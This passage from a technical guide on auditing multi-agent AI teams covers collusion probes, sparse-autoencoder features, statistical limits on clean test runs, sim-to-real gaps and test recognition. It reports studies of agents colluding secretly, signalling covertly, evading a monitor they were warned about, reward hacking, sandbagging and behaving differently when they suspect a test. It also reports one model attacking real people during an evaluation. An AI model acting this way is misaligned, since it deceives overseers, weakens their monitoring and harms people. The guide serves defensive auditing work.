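4. The network weights each concept by its relevance to the overall situation and to the other agents' concepts, then calculates the value of each action from the weighted sum.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on StarCraft battles and a foraging game, where it performed competitively. The weights show which slots counted most in a decision, but training doesn't assign a meaning to any slot. Requiring the network to reconstruct the observation keeps information in the concepts but doesn't make them readable, so a person still has to work out what each slot means and may get it wrong. The overall situation in step 4 also comes from every agent's concepts, so the drones would have to exchange concepts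 by radio, and an auditor would have to test what happens when the radio fails. Labelled concepts seem the better choice for the corridor, where an engineer can easily list what matters.

### NARCBench: combining readings from several agents

Language models don't come with a concept layer, but a tester with white-box access can train a probe on their internal activity. The tester records the activity in examples with and without some property, and fits a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's weights define a direction *d*, and the score for new activity *z* is

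*s* = *z* · *d*,

which measures how far the activity points in that direction.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, used probes to look for secret collusion. In the core part of their three-part benchmark, NARCBench, four agents form a committee that chooses between two options, in 50 scenarios from 17 fields. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides which of two patients gets a liver. Two members have private instructions to favour the patient with the worse prognosis, because the hospital's biggest donor wants it, and not to mention the donor. These two first agree on a plan in a private channel. All four then debate publicly for three rounds and make a recommendation. In the control runs, all four have honest instructions.

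Rose and colleagues trained the probe on the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders clearly coordinated and voted as planned. They then applied it unchanged to two other kinds of task. The transfer tasks have 72 runs in six settings, including sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation. The steganography task has 40 runs of blackjack, in which one player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through innocent-looking table talk.

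A probe gives one score per agent, but the auditor needs a verdict on the group. Rose and colleagues tried five ways of combining the agents' activity. The simplest, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score. Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Asymmetry Probe feeds four summary statistics of the scores into a second classifier. Sorted Concatenation ranks the agents by score and gives their full activity to a classifier. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activity is, without using the scores.

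Deception Split assumes that exactly two of the four agents collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, avoid this assumption with a scan over every possible group *C* of suspects. For each group they calculate

(average score in *C* − average score outside *C*) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/|rest|),

and keep the group with the highest value. Made-up scores show how the three rules differ:

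| Scores of the four agents | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 3, 3, 3, 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If a discussion about fraud raises everyone's score, Peak Suspicion gives a false alarm and the other two rules don't. But the scores in the last row could also come from four colluders, whom only Peak Suspicion would catch.

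Rose and colleagues report results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusion run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. On the core scenarios, the best methods reached 1.00 for all four models tested. On the other tasks, the results depended on the model and the method:

| Model | Transfer: best method | Transfer: worst | Blackjack: best method | Blackjack: worst |
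|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 (Split) | 0.48 (Alignment) | 1.00 (several) | 0.99 (Split) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 (Asymmetry) | 0.73 (Alignment) | 1.00 (several) | 0.99 (Split) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 (Asymmetry) | 0.58 (Alignment) | 1.00 (Sorted) | 0.76 (Alignment) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 (Alignment) | 0.56 (Peak) | 0.99 (Alignment) | 0.40 (Split) |

The blackjack result is impressive because the collusion is hard to find in the text. Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 collusion runs from the transcripts, even when given examples from the probes' training data. But the "best" columns make the method look better than it would in an audit, since Rose and colleagues picked each model's best rule after seeing the results. An auditor has to choose a rule beforehand, and Activation Alignment was the worst choice on the transfer tasks for three models and the best for the fourth.

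The scores also fall under more realistic conditions. At a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the best method for Llama caught only 38% of the transfer collusion. When the two colluders were in a group of eight agents instead of four, the best transfer score for Qwen dropped from 0.88 to 0.64.

Rose and colleagues then tested agents that nobody had told to collude. Pairs of agents reviewed each other's work, but a bug kept them from seeing enough of it to check. By the researchers' count, at least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds, and only two of those rounds showed it in words. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best reached 0.73. The researchers aren't sure whether these agents colluded deliberately or just judged badly, so some labels may be wrong.

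### Detecting an instruction or a decision

In NARCBench, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, regardless of what the agent decided to do. Rose and colleagues took the transfer results as evidence against this possibility, but the colluders in the transfer tasks also have such an instruction, so the results don't rule it out.

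To test this directly, Mohsin and Rahman reran the 50 committee scenarios with the model Qwen3-14B and added refusers. These agents received the same instruction and invitation, plus a sentence stating that they had decided not to take part.

| Probe | AUROC, colluders against refusers |
|---|---|
| Trained as in NARCBench | 0.46 |
| Trained with refusers among the honest examples | 1.00 |
| The same retrained probe, with the instruction and private messages deleted from the agents' input | 0.61 |

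The NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from refusers at all. Retraining the probe improved the separation, but most of the gain disappeared when the instruction to collude and the refusal sentence were removed. The retrained probe had mostly learned to detect the prompt. It also flagged 59% of runs in which agents had the instruction but never acted on it.

Deleting text gives the probe input unlike its training data, which might explain some of the drop. It can't explain the whole drop, because another probe, described below, still scored 0.73 after the same deletion. On two other models and a code-review task, the retrained probe kept more of its accuracy (0.75 to 0.80), so most, but not all, of the signal comes from the instruction.

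Timing can also inflate the results. NARCBench scores its core runs after the vote, when a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reaches 0.990 without using any model internals. Before the vote, the same rule detects nothing. An auditor should therefore score each run before the outcome is known and count both failed and successful attempts.

A tester who wrote the agents' prompts already knows which agents were asked to collude, but wants to know which ones will. Mohsin and Rahman therefore gave agents the same invitation to collude and told them they could choose whether to accept. A probe trained to separate the agents that joined from those that refused scored 0.98 on new scenarios. In the main committee test, however, it detected only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and more training examples didn't help. During testing, reading the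 agents' private channel and counting their votes is easier than using a probe.

Probes are more useful when the goal doesn't appear in any prompt, as can happen when an auditor receives a model from a supplier and doesn't know how it was trained. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned a model on colluders' replies, which put the goal in its weights, and gave it only honest instructions. It voted for the wrong option 96% of the time. The retrained probe separated agents running this model from agents running a model fine-tuned on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995, or 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the wrong option in public.

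The probe's alarm threshold did not carry over, though. The probe flagged every run with the implanted goal but also 21% of the runs with the honest fine-tuned model. The test covered ten scenarios, and the probe may have reacted to traces of the colluders' writing style rather than to a goal. An auditor could use the probe to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to reject one.

### Features from Diplomacy training runs

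A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of candidate features. It is a small network that converts a model's activity *x* into a much longer list of numbers,

*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*),

where *W* and *b* are learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards it for reconstructing *x* from *z* while keeping most of *z* at zero. Each piece of text then activates only a few features, and many of them turn out to match something a person can name.

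In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied this to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. They trained a Qwen3 model to play it in two runs, and the model improved in one and stalled in the other. A separate model, Google's Gemma, read the transcripts, and the autoencoder split Gemma's activity, rather than the player's, into about 262,000 features. The method therefore works without access to the player's weights, but it describes what the player wrote and did, so it can't reveal a plan that left no trace in the transcript.

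The researchers looked for features whose frequency rose or fell during training. A language model described each feature and grouped similar ones into hypotheses. One hypothesis was that the player increasingly posed as Napoleon, and another was that it increasingly divided the map into "your area" and "my area". For comparison, the researchers had language models summarise the transcripts and propose hypotheses directly.

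To check the hypotheses, three experts on language models that play Diplomacy rated whether each one was helpful. Language-model judges then guessed which of two short excerpts came from early in training and which came from late, with and without seeing the hypothesis.

| Source of the hypotheses | Rated helpful by experts | Significantly improved the judges' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 85% | 26 of 29 |
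| Single features | 63% | 9 of 20 |
| Language-model summaries | 90% | 3 of 14 |

The hypotheses experts liked best were the least useful for prediction. The short excerpts may partly explain this, because the summaries describe strategies that unfold over a whole game. The counts for single features and summaries may also be too high, since none of the examples Yan and colleagues list for these two groups is statistically significant.

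They then gave 32 volunteers the guessing task, using 18 of the hypotheses. Knowing about the divided map raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, and knowing about the imperial role-play raised it by 35. A hypothesis about switching to foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because some of the excerpts contained no foreign language. The individual figures are rough because each hypothesis got about 15 responses, but they are still a good reason to judge an internal finding by what it helps people predict rather than by how convincing it sounds.

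The features also revealed a form of reward hacking. The player earned 0.02 points for each message it sent in certain phases, and learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no points. A simple text search confirmed both kinds of duplication. An auditor who checked only the rewarded behaviour would have missed the duplicate diary entries.

By the sixth batch of training, features distinguished the player in the stalled run from the player in the successful run, three batches before their scores diverged. Nearly all of the difference came from one feature, for correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. Counting calls to that tool in the log would probably have revealed the same problem with far less work, once somebody knew to count them.

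### Why play must continue after an internal change

Probes and features show what information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. Drone A's activity might reveal B's position perfectly even if A steers by the lamp instead. To find out whether A uses the information, a tester has to change that activity and see whether A's behaviour changes, just as replacing a message tests whether an agent uses the message.

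In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play simple games for ten rounds. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Without communication, the models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time, averaged over four models and four games. When each model could send one non-binding sentence before acting, the rate fell to 18.9%.

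To look for the internal cause, the researchers compared a model's activity after messages that appealed to mutual benefit with its activity after messages that put the sender first. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gave a direction *d*. They then removed that direction from the activity *h* each time the model chose an action:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*.

If *h* is (3, 4) and *d* is (1, 0), for instance, *h*′ is (0, 4).

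The quick way to measure the effect would be to take the log of a finished game, apply the change at each round and record what the model would now choose. This can give the wrong answer, because the log contains the actions of the unchanged model. Suppose that a model always repeats its last action, and that the change makes it always do the opposite of its last action:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
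|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Changed model, original log | – | defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Changed model, game played again | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect | cooperate |

In the original log, the model's previous action is "cooperate" in every round, so the model always outputs "defect". The tester would conclude that the change makes the model always defect. But when the game is played again, the model alternates between the two actions. The other player would also react to the new actions, changing the game further.

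Lorè and colleagues therefore let each game continue from the changed actions and compared it with an unchanged game that had the same setting and random seed. Removing the direction in layers up to 18 of the network's 28 made no significant difference. Removing it at layer 22 raised the rate at which Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action, from 6% to 70%. The model alternated between actions, much as in the invented example, and was confident about each one, so it was not choosing at random.

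This shows that the model's play depends on the direction, but it is weaker evidence that this direction matters more than others. The researchers didn't remove a random direction for comparison, so removing almost any direction at that layer might have had a similar effect. The two kinds of message also recommended different actions, so *d* may represent the recommended action rather than the appeal to mutual benefit.

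When Mohsin and Rahman removed their probe's direction while colluders wrote, the share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%. When they removed a random direction instead, the share was 43%. Adding the probe's direction to agents that had refused to collude did not make them collude. The colluders' activity along this direction therefore helps them succeed, but it isn't enough to cause collusion. For an auditor, the removal result is better evidence than a high probe score because it links the internal reading to what the group does.

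### What can run outside the test bench

Interventions on a model's internals are mostly suited to testing before deployment. Lorè and colleagues ran 60 games at each of 14 layers, or 840 games per model, to study one direction in one type of game. Interventions also need repeated runs from the same starting state, which a live system can't provide. Sparse autoencoders take a lot of preparation too, since somebody has to label the features and compare them across many transcripts.

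A trained probe needs very little computation. The model already produces the activity that the probe reads, so the probe only has to multiply a few thousand numbers by fixed weights and add them up. Mohsin and Rahman ran theirs as a live alarm during the committee discussions. It caught 93% of collusion attempts before the vote and gave false alarms in 0.8% of discussions without collusion. If one discussion in 1,000 involved collusion, the probe would give about nine false alarms for each correct one.

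The alarm usually went off in the round when the colluders received their instruction, so it has the weakness already described. This weakness matters less at runtime than in testing, because an operator may not know that an attacker has inserted an instruction into a document an agent read. The operator would want to know about the instruction even if the agent refused it.

Live probes are also easy to miscalibrate. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the probe between the committee and code-review tasks, a threshold set for 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. When they warned the agents that a monitor was reading their internal state, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. These agents were only prompted, and agents trained against the probe might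 evade it better.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that his team's tools form the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A customer who rents a closed model has no white-box access, so has to rely on the provider for such monitors.

The practical approach, as in the ATLIS framework, is therefore to run probes live and keep interventions to testing before deployment. Testers still have to prepare the probes for live use. They can test them on agents that refuse, unfamiliar wordings and agents that know about the monitor, and set the threshold using honest runs of the task the team will do. In the tunnel, a probe could check many times a second whether drone A's network represents B, and hold A back if it doesn't. Finding out whether A's braking depends on that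 signal or on a lamp would take hundreds of simulated flights.

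## What a passed audit does and does not show

Suppose the four drones complete 3,000 test flights without a collision or deadlock. The operator wants to know how often they could still fail in service.

### What 3,000 clean runs establish

If each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, a tester can rule out any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is

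*p*ₘₐₓ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If an audit of 3,000 runs finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, a team of agents that does 10,000 tasks a day would fail about 10 times a day and still have about a 5% chance of passing the audit. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the audit can't establish that. If one of the 3,000 runs had failed, the limit would be about 0.16%.

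To get the limit down to one failure in a million, the tester needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3 million

clean runs. At ten minutes per flight, that is 57 years of flying. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time would need three weeks, but the limit would then apply only to simulated flights.

The 3/*n* limit on the failure rate assumes that the *n* test runs are a fair sample of the work the team of agents will do. Stress tests are deliberately unrepresentative, so the limit doesn't apply to a team that passes one. Testing every pair of faults doesn't measure how often failures occur either. The count of runs also has to restart after a repair, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

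### Fifty runs of one scenario

A tester is more likely to write 60 scenarios and run each one 50 times than to write 3,000 different ones. If the policy handles a scenario well once, it will probably do so again, so the 50th run adds much less information than the first.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If each scenario has *m* runs, and the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario have correlation ρ, then *n* runs are worth about

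*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 runs are worth 3,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.2) ≈ 278, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The table applies the same correlation to other plans.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Worth | Limit | Possible failures in 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
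| 600 | 5 | 3,000 | 1,667 | 0.18% | 18 |
| 60 | 50 | 3,000 | 278 | 1.1% | 107 |
| 60 | 500 | 30,000 | 298 | 1.0% | 100 |

Running the same 60 scenarios ten times as often hardly lowers the limit. However often the tester repeats them, they can't give more information than 60 / 0.2 = 300 independent runs. New scenarios add far more information than repeats, although repeats are still needed to find a fault that occurs only occasionally in a given scenario.

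A tester can't calculate ρ from a clean test, because without failures the tester can't see whether failures cluster. The tester has to assume a value or estimate it from related data, such as the failures of an earlier version or the smallest distance between two drones in each flight.

Copies of one model are likely to make highly correlated errors because they have the same weights and often nearly the same prompt. A scenario that misleads the model once will tend to mislead it again. Random sampling changes an agent's wording more often than it changes a firm misjudgement, so using a different random seed for each run doesn't make the runs independent.

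The same problem arises between agents within one run. Suppose two agents check every report, and each misses 1% of errors. If they miss errors independently, both miss the same one in 1 case out of 10,000. With a correlation of 0.2, the figure is

0.01² + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0021,

or about 1 in 480. If they are copies that always miss the same errors, it is 1 in 100, and the second checker adds nothing.

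### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. For airliners, the usual target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion hours of flight. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the shortcut of having several separately written programs check each other and then multiplying the programs' failure rates to get a rate for the whole system. That calculation requires the programs to fail independently, and establishing this at such low rates would also take an impractical amount of testing.

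In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* what a clean record should lead an engineer to expect. If the engineer begins with no opinion, treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after *n* clean runs

P(next *m* runs all succeed) = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After a number of clean runs, the chance that the same number again will all be clean is almost exactly one half. An audit of 3,000 clean runs therefore gives only a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will be clean, and a team of agents that does 10,000 tasks a day gets through 3,000 in about seven hours.

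Engineers can be more confident in a system that passes its tests if they already have other evidence that it is safe. Suppose that a shared electronic token controls access to the corridor, and that a review of its code makes engineers 90% sure that two drones can never enter at once. If the fault they might have missed would cause a collision in 1 flight out of 1,000, then 3,000 flights without a collision raise their confidence to 99.5%. If it would cause a collision in only 1 flight out of a million, the same 3,000 flights leave their confidence at 90.0%. Testing is very good at ruling out common faults, but confidence that rare ones are absent has to come from elsewhere, such as a mathematical proof, a design simple enough to check completely, or long experience with a nearly identical system.

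Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone insufficient for "anything more than everyday risks". They think a claim of less than one failure in a billion also requires near-complete understanding of how the system works and what could go wrong. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning, whose inner workings come from training on examples rather than from a design that engineers can follow. Interpretability methods may eventually change that, but a probe with a known false-alarm rate is still far from providing that understanding.

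Passing solo tests doesn't show that agents will work well together, since agents A and B both passed theirs and still deadlocked at the corridor.

In practice, testing can support a claim like "fewer than one failed inspection in 1,000". A claim like "fewer than one fatal collision in a billion flights" needs evidence about something simpler than the drones' policies, such as the token or an emergency brake.

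### SimVerity: 240 passes and 42 failures

All these limits apply to the test bench. If the bench differs from the real tunnel, running it more often doesn't reduce the difference. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured such a difference in a home where AI agents control the lights. They ran matched trials in a simulator and on real devices, with a camera as an independent witness. The quantity they wanted was

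false clearance risk = P(real run fails | simulated run passes).

The simulator passed all 240 trials with individual lights. How many of the real trials failed depended on the definition of success.

| Definition of success | Real trials that failed |
|---|---|
| The software reports completion at the set moment | 240 of 240 |
| The software reports the right state when the agent checks | 20 of 240 |
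| The camera sees the right state when the agent checks | 42 of 240 |
| The light is in the right state once it has settled | 0 of 240 |

In the 42 failures, a light was still on a fraction of a second after an agent had switched it off. By the 3/*n* rule, 240 simulated trials without a failure would put the failure rate below 1.2%, but the camera showed a rate of 17.5%. Ten times as many simulated trials would have lowered the calculated limit to 0.12% without changing how the lamps behaved. The 17.5% is not a typical rate for a home, because the trials deliberately included checks as early as a twentieth of a second after the command.

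A delay that is harmless in a lamp could matter in the tunnel. If drone B's software reports B's exit from the corridor half a second before B leaves, and drone A enters because of that report, the two may collide. A pass criterion for the drones therefore has to state when to check whether the corridor is empty and which instrument to use.

*SimVerity* gives one of three verdicts on each combination of conditions it audits:

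- *Clear*: the evidence from the real devices supports the simulator's pass.
- *Abstain*: the evidence isn't good enough to judge, for instance because part of the trace is missing.
- *Escalate*: runs that passed in the simulator have failed on the real devices.

The second verdict prevents missing evidence from counting as success. Before each session, the camera must pass a test of whether it can distinguish a light that is on from one that is off. Changing daylight disqualified two early sessions. An audit that dropped every trial its camera couldn't classify, without disclosing this, might report near-perfect agreement, so Zhan and colleagues publish the number of abstentions with every result.

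They also tried to predict where the simulator would be wrong. From the measured trials, they calculated a failure risk for each combination of success criterion, action and type of device connection. They fixed these figures before applying them to a new arrangement in which a door sensor switches a lamp. In all 11 sessions, the predictions did better than a simpler method that ignored the success criterion. But in seven of the eight sessions in the second group, where curtains controlled the light, a plain table of each device's measured delays did better than the predictions. These results support measuring the real devices more than they support any particular way of making predictions from the measurements.

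Six of those eight sessions had exactly the same pattern of passes and failures across their 12 trials. The 96 trials in that group therefore provide much less evidence than 96 independent trials would, even though each ran on real hardware.

A second simulator did not help either. In the 160 cases that Zhan and colleagues replayed, the two simulators gave the same verdict whenever both produced one, so they missed the same failures. Requiring both to pass reduced the false clearance risk by 1.25 percentage points, but only because the second simulator's clock was too coarse to produce a verdict in a quarter of the cases.

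When an agent chooses its own actions, a simulated run and a real one may not be comparable, because the agent may depart from the planned scenario. With two custom-built agents, only 52% to 88% of runs matched that scenario. Changing one agent's model and the service that ran it raised its match rate to 100%. Matches would be less likely with a team of agents. If each of four agents independently followed the plan in 88% of runs, all four would do so in only 60%.

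Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the audit in an office and a second home. In 200 trials in total, they found no false clearances for completion, reported state or settled state. The relays there report a change only after the device has confirmed it. The size of the gap between simulator and reality therefore depends on the equipment, and the main results come from one home. An auditor should copy the method and take new measurements at each site.

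Some failures also take longer to appear than an audit allows. For example, three thousand ten-minute runs can't reveal a fault that develops over two days. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of its model Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that, by Anthropic's account, the most concerning behaviour appeared only after this review, in monitored internal use. Long runs with network access had been hard to test in 24 hours.

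### When a model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently when it is being tested. Test recognition is when a model notices or suspects that it is in a test. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation. This figure is from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), which describes UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

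A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and neither the thought nor the belief proves that it acted differently. But models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and the transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing, and the newest of each company's closed models did best. The models may be partly responding to writing style, since 11% of the variation in scores for real transcripts depended on which model had written them.

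The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 96% of 3,000 clean runs, but almost never does in service. Only 120 runs then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If its behaviour depends entirely on the suspicion, the limit on its failure rate in service is

1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 2.5%,

or about 250 failures in 10,000 tasks instead of 10. If its behaviour doesn't depend on the suspicion at all, the full 3,000 runs count and the limit is still 0.1%. The same clean result therefore supports very different conclusions, and counting the runs in which the model mentions a test doesn't settle which is right.

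Even that count may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the problem may be more common than the company believes. If one agent writes "this looks like an exercise" in a shared channel, it could also make the others suspicious, so testers should search the whole trace, not only the reasoning of the agent they are assessing.

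Li and colleagues point out that recognizing a test can distort a model's results in either direction. The model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nobody will be hurt. It may also deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities. A bad result might therefore seem as easy to dismiss as a good one.

A case from July 2026 is a good reason not to dismiss a failed test just because the model thought it was being tested. During a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that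 an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that wrongly decides that people are simulated can do the same after deployment, so test recognition weakens a pass more than it weakens a failure.

### Making tests harder to recognise

One response is to make the tasks more realistic. UK AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company, starting from Anthropic's open-source testing tool Petri. Models considered the possibility of a test much less often than with Petri alone. The institute also took tasks from its staff's real use of Claude Code and ran them in the test environment, to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. Knowing the cause helps a tester decide whether to rewrite an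 implausible task or replace fake-looking files or tools. But a lower rate of suspicion doesn't by itself prove that the results predict behaviour after deployment.

Replaying real use has better evidence behind it, because researchers have compared its forecasts with what happened later. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, and counted the same kinds in real conversations after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

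The new model mentioned or suspected a test about as often in the replays as in real use. For misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases. OpenAI's usual difficult test prompts did so in 54% of cases on the same categories, little better than chance.

Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service, for example in how tools responded. With a perfect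 copy of the service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues' work on chat and Zhan and colleagues' work with lamps both found that a test can use realistic situations and still be wrong because the equipment around the model differs.

The method also has a detection limit. Williams and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least 0.003% of replies, or 3 in 100,000. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 independent replies with no such misbehaviour. A rate just below the threshold could still produce nearly 30,000 cases in a billion replies.

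A tester could audit a new team of agents by replaying a recorded run up to the moment when two agents need the same file, then letting the new team continue from there. The team would have to run for several steps, because a deadlock or a cascade involves several actions by several agents. The tools would also have to respond to actions that never occurred in the original run. Audits matter most for new kinds of team, but these have no earlier runs to replay.

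With white-box access, a tester can examine the effect of recognition directly. The method is to find the internal signal that accompanies it, weaken the signal and repeat the same scenarios:

recognition effect = failure rate with the signal weakened − failure rate with the signal intact.

A positive result means the model behaves better when it suspects a test. As with other internal changes, the tester should also weaken a random signal for comparison. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which changing signals of test awareness altered safety-related behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also found signals that persisted when researchers rewrote the prompts and that researchers could change from inside the model.

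*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models think about tests in different ways, with different effects on their behavior. There may therefore be no single signal of test awareness to weaken. A model that thinks a test measures its abilities may be more willing to comply with a harmful request than one that thinks the test checks its ethics. Reducing all such thoughts together could have opposite effects that cancel out, leaving the average failure rate unchanged.

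Companies already use internal checks, but they don't always report how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, which an auditor needs to know. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the safety document for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts, internal readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. According to cheema, the document contains little or nothing on whether this awareness made those choices safer or less safe, or by how much. The goal cheema describes is evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. An audit that measured this could accept a model that recognises every test, as long as recognising them didn't change its behaviour.

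### Robots and language models

The limits on failure rates apply equally to robot policies and language models. Robot policies are usually easier to test in large numbers, because a simulator can run a small network millions of times, while each run of a language-model team may take minutes and many thousands of tokens. But a robot simulator has to reproduce friction, air currents, dust and delays, so the difference between simulation and real conditions is often the bigger problem for robots. Agent teams that work only with software can be tested on copies of their real tools, but the people and outside agents they deal with are hard to copy.

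A passed audit can be weaker evidence when its test runs depend on one another. If a drone's policy always chooses the same action for the same observation, repeating an identical simulated flight adds no evidence, so the tester has to vary something, such as the wind or the starting positions.

Test recognition in the strict sense is a problem only for language models and the robots they control. A small policy trained to fly a drone can't reason about why it is in a tunnel, but it can still depend on something that exists only on the test bench, such as the blue team's lamp, and fail without it. Randomly changing the lamps, walls and lighting between runs is a good way to detect this dependence, because a policy with fixed weights won't start looking for other clues. A language model may work out from the task itself that it is in a test, for example because a password has been left in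 an open file. If the tester removes the password, the model may still notice another clue, such as the company in the scenario having no other customers. If a language model plans the drones' route and a trained policy flies them, the tester has to check for both problems.

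## From test results to operating limits and repeat audits

Audit results become useful in service once the operator turns them into limits on what the system may do. The approved tasks, permissions and conditions make up the operating envelope. A runtime monitor raises an alarm before the system reaches these limits, and unexpected events in service lead to further testing.

### Choosing the alarm level

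Suppose testers block a growing share of the drones' radio messages and fly 1,000 test flights at each level, with these invented results:

| Messages lost | 0% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlocks in 1,000 flights | 0 | 1 | 4 | 62 | 171 |

Deadlocks rise sharply above 20%, so that is the limit. The alarm has to go off earlier, because the monitor can only estimate the loss and the drones need time to stop. If every message carries a number, the receiver can count the gaps. For a sample of *n* messages, a reasonable alarm level is

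20% − growth during the delay − 1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / *n*).

The last term allows for sampling error. It ensures that the monitor will detect a true loss of 20% about 95% of the time.

Suppose the monitor receives 100 messages in ten seconds, the drones need five more seconds to stop, and the loss can grow by 0.2 percentage points per second. The loss can then grow by 3 points over the 15 seconds, and the sampling error is 6.6 points, which puts the alarm level at 10.4%, or 11 lost messages out of 100. But if 5% of messages normally get lost, 11 or more will be missing by chance in about 1.1% of samples. A ten-minute flight has 60 samples, so the monitor would ground about half of all flights even though message loss was normal.

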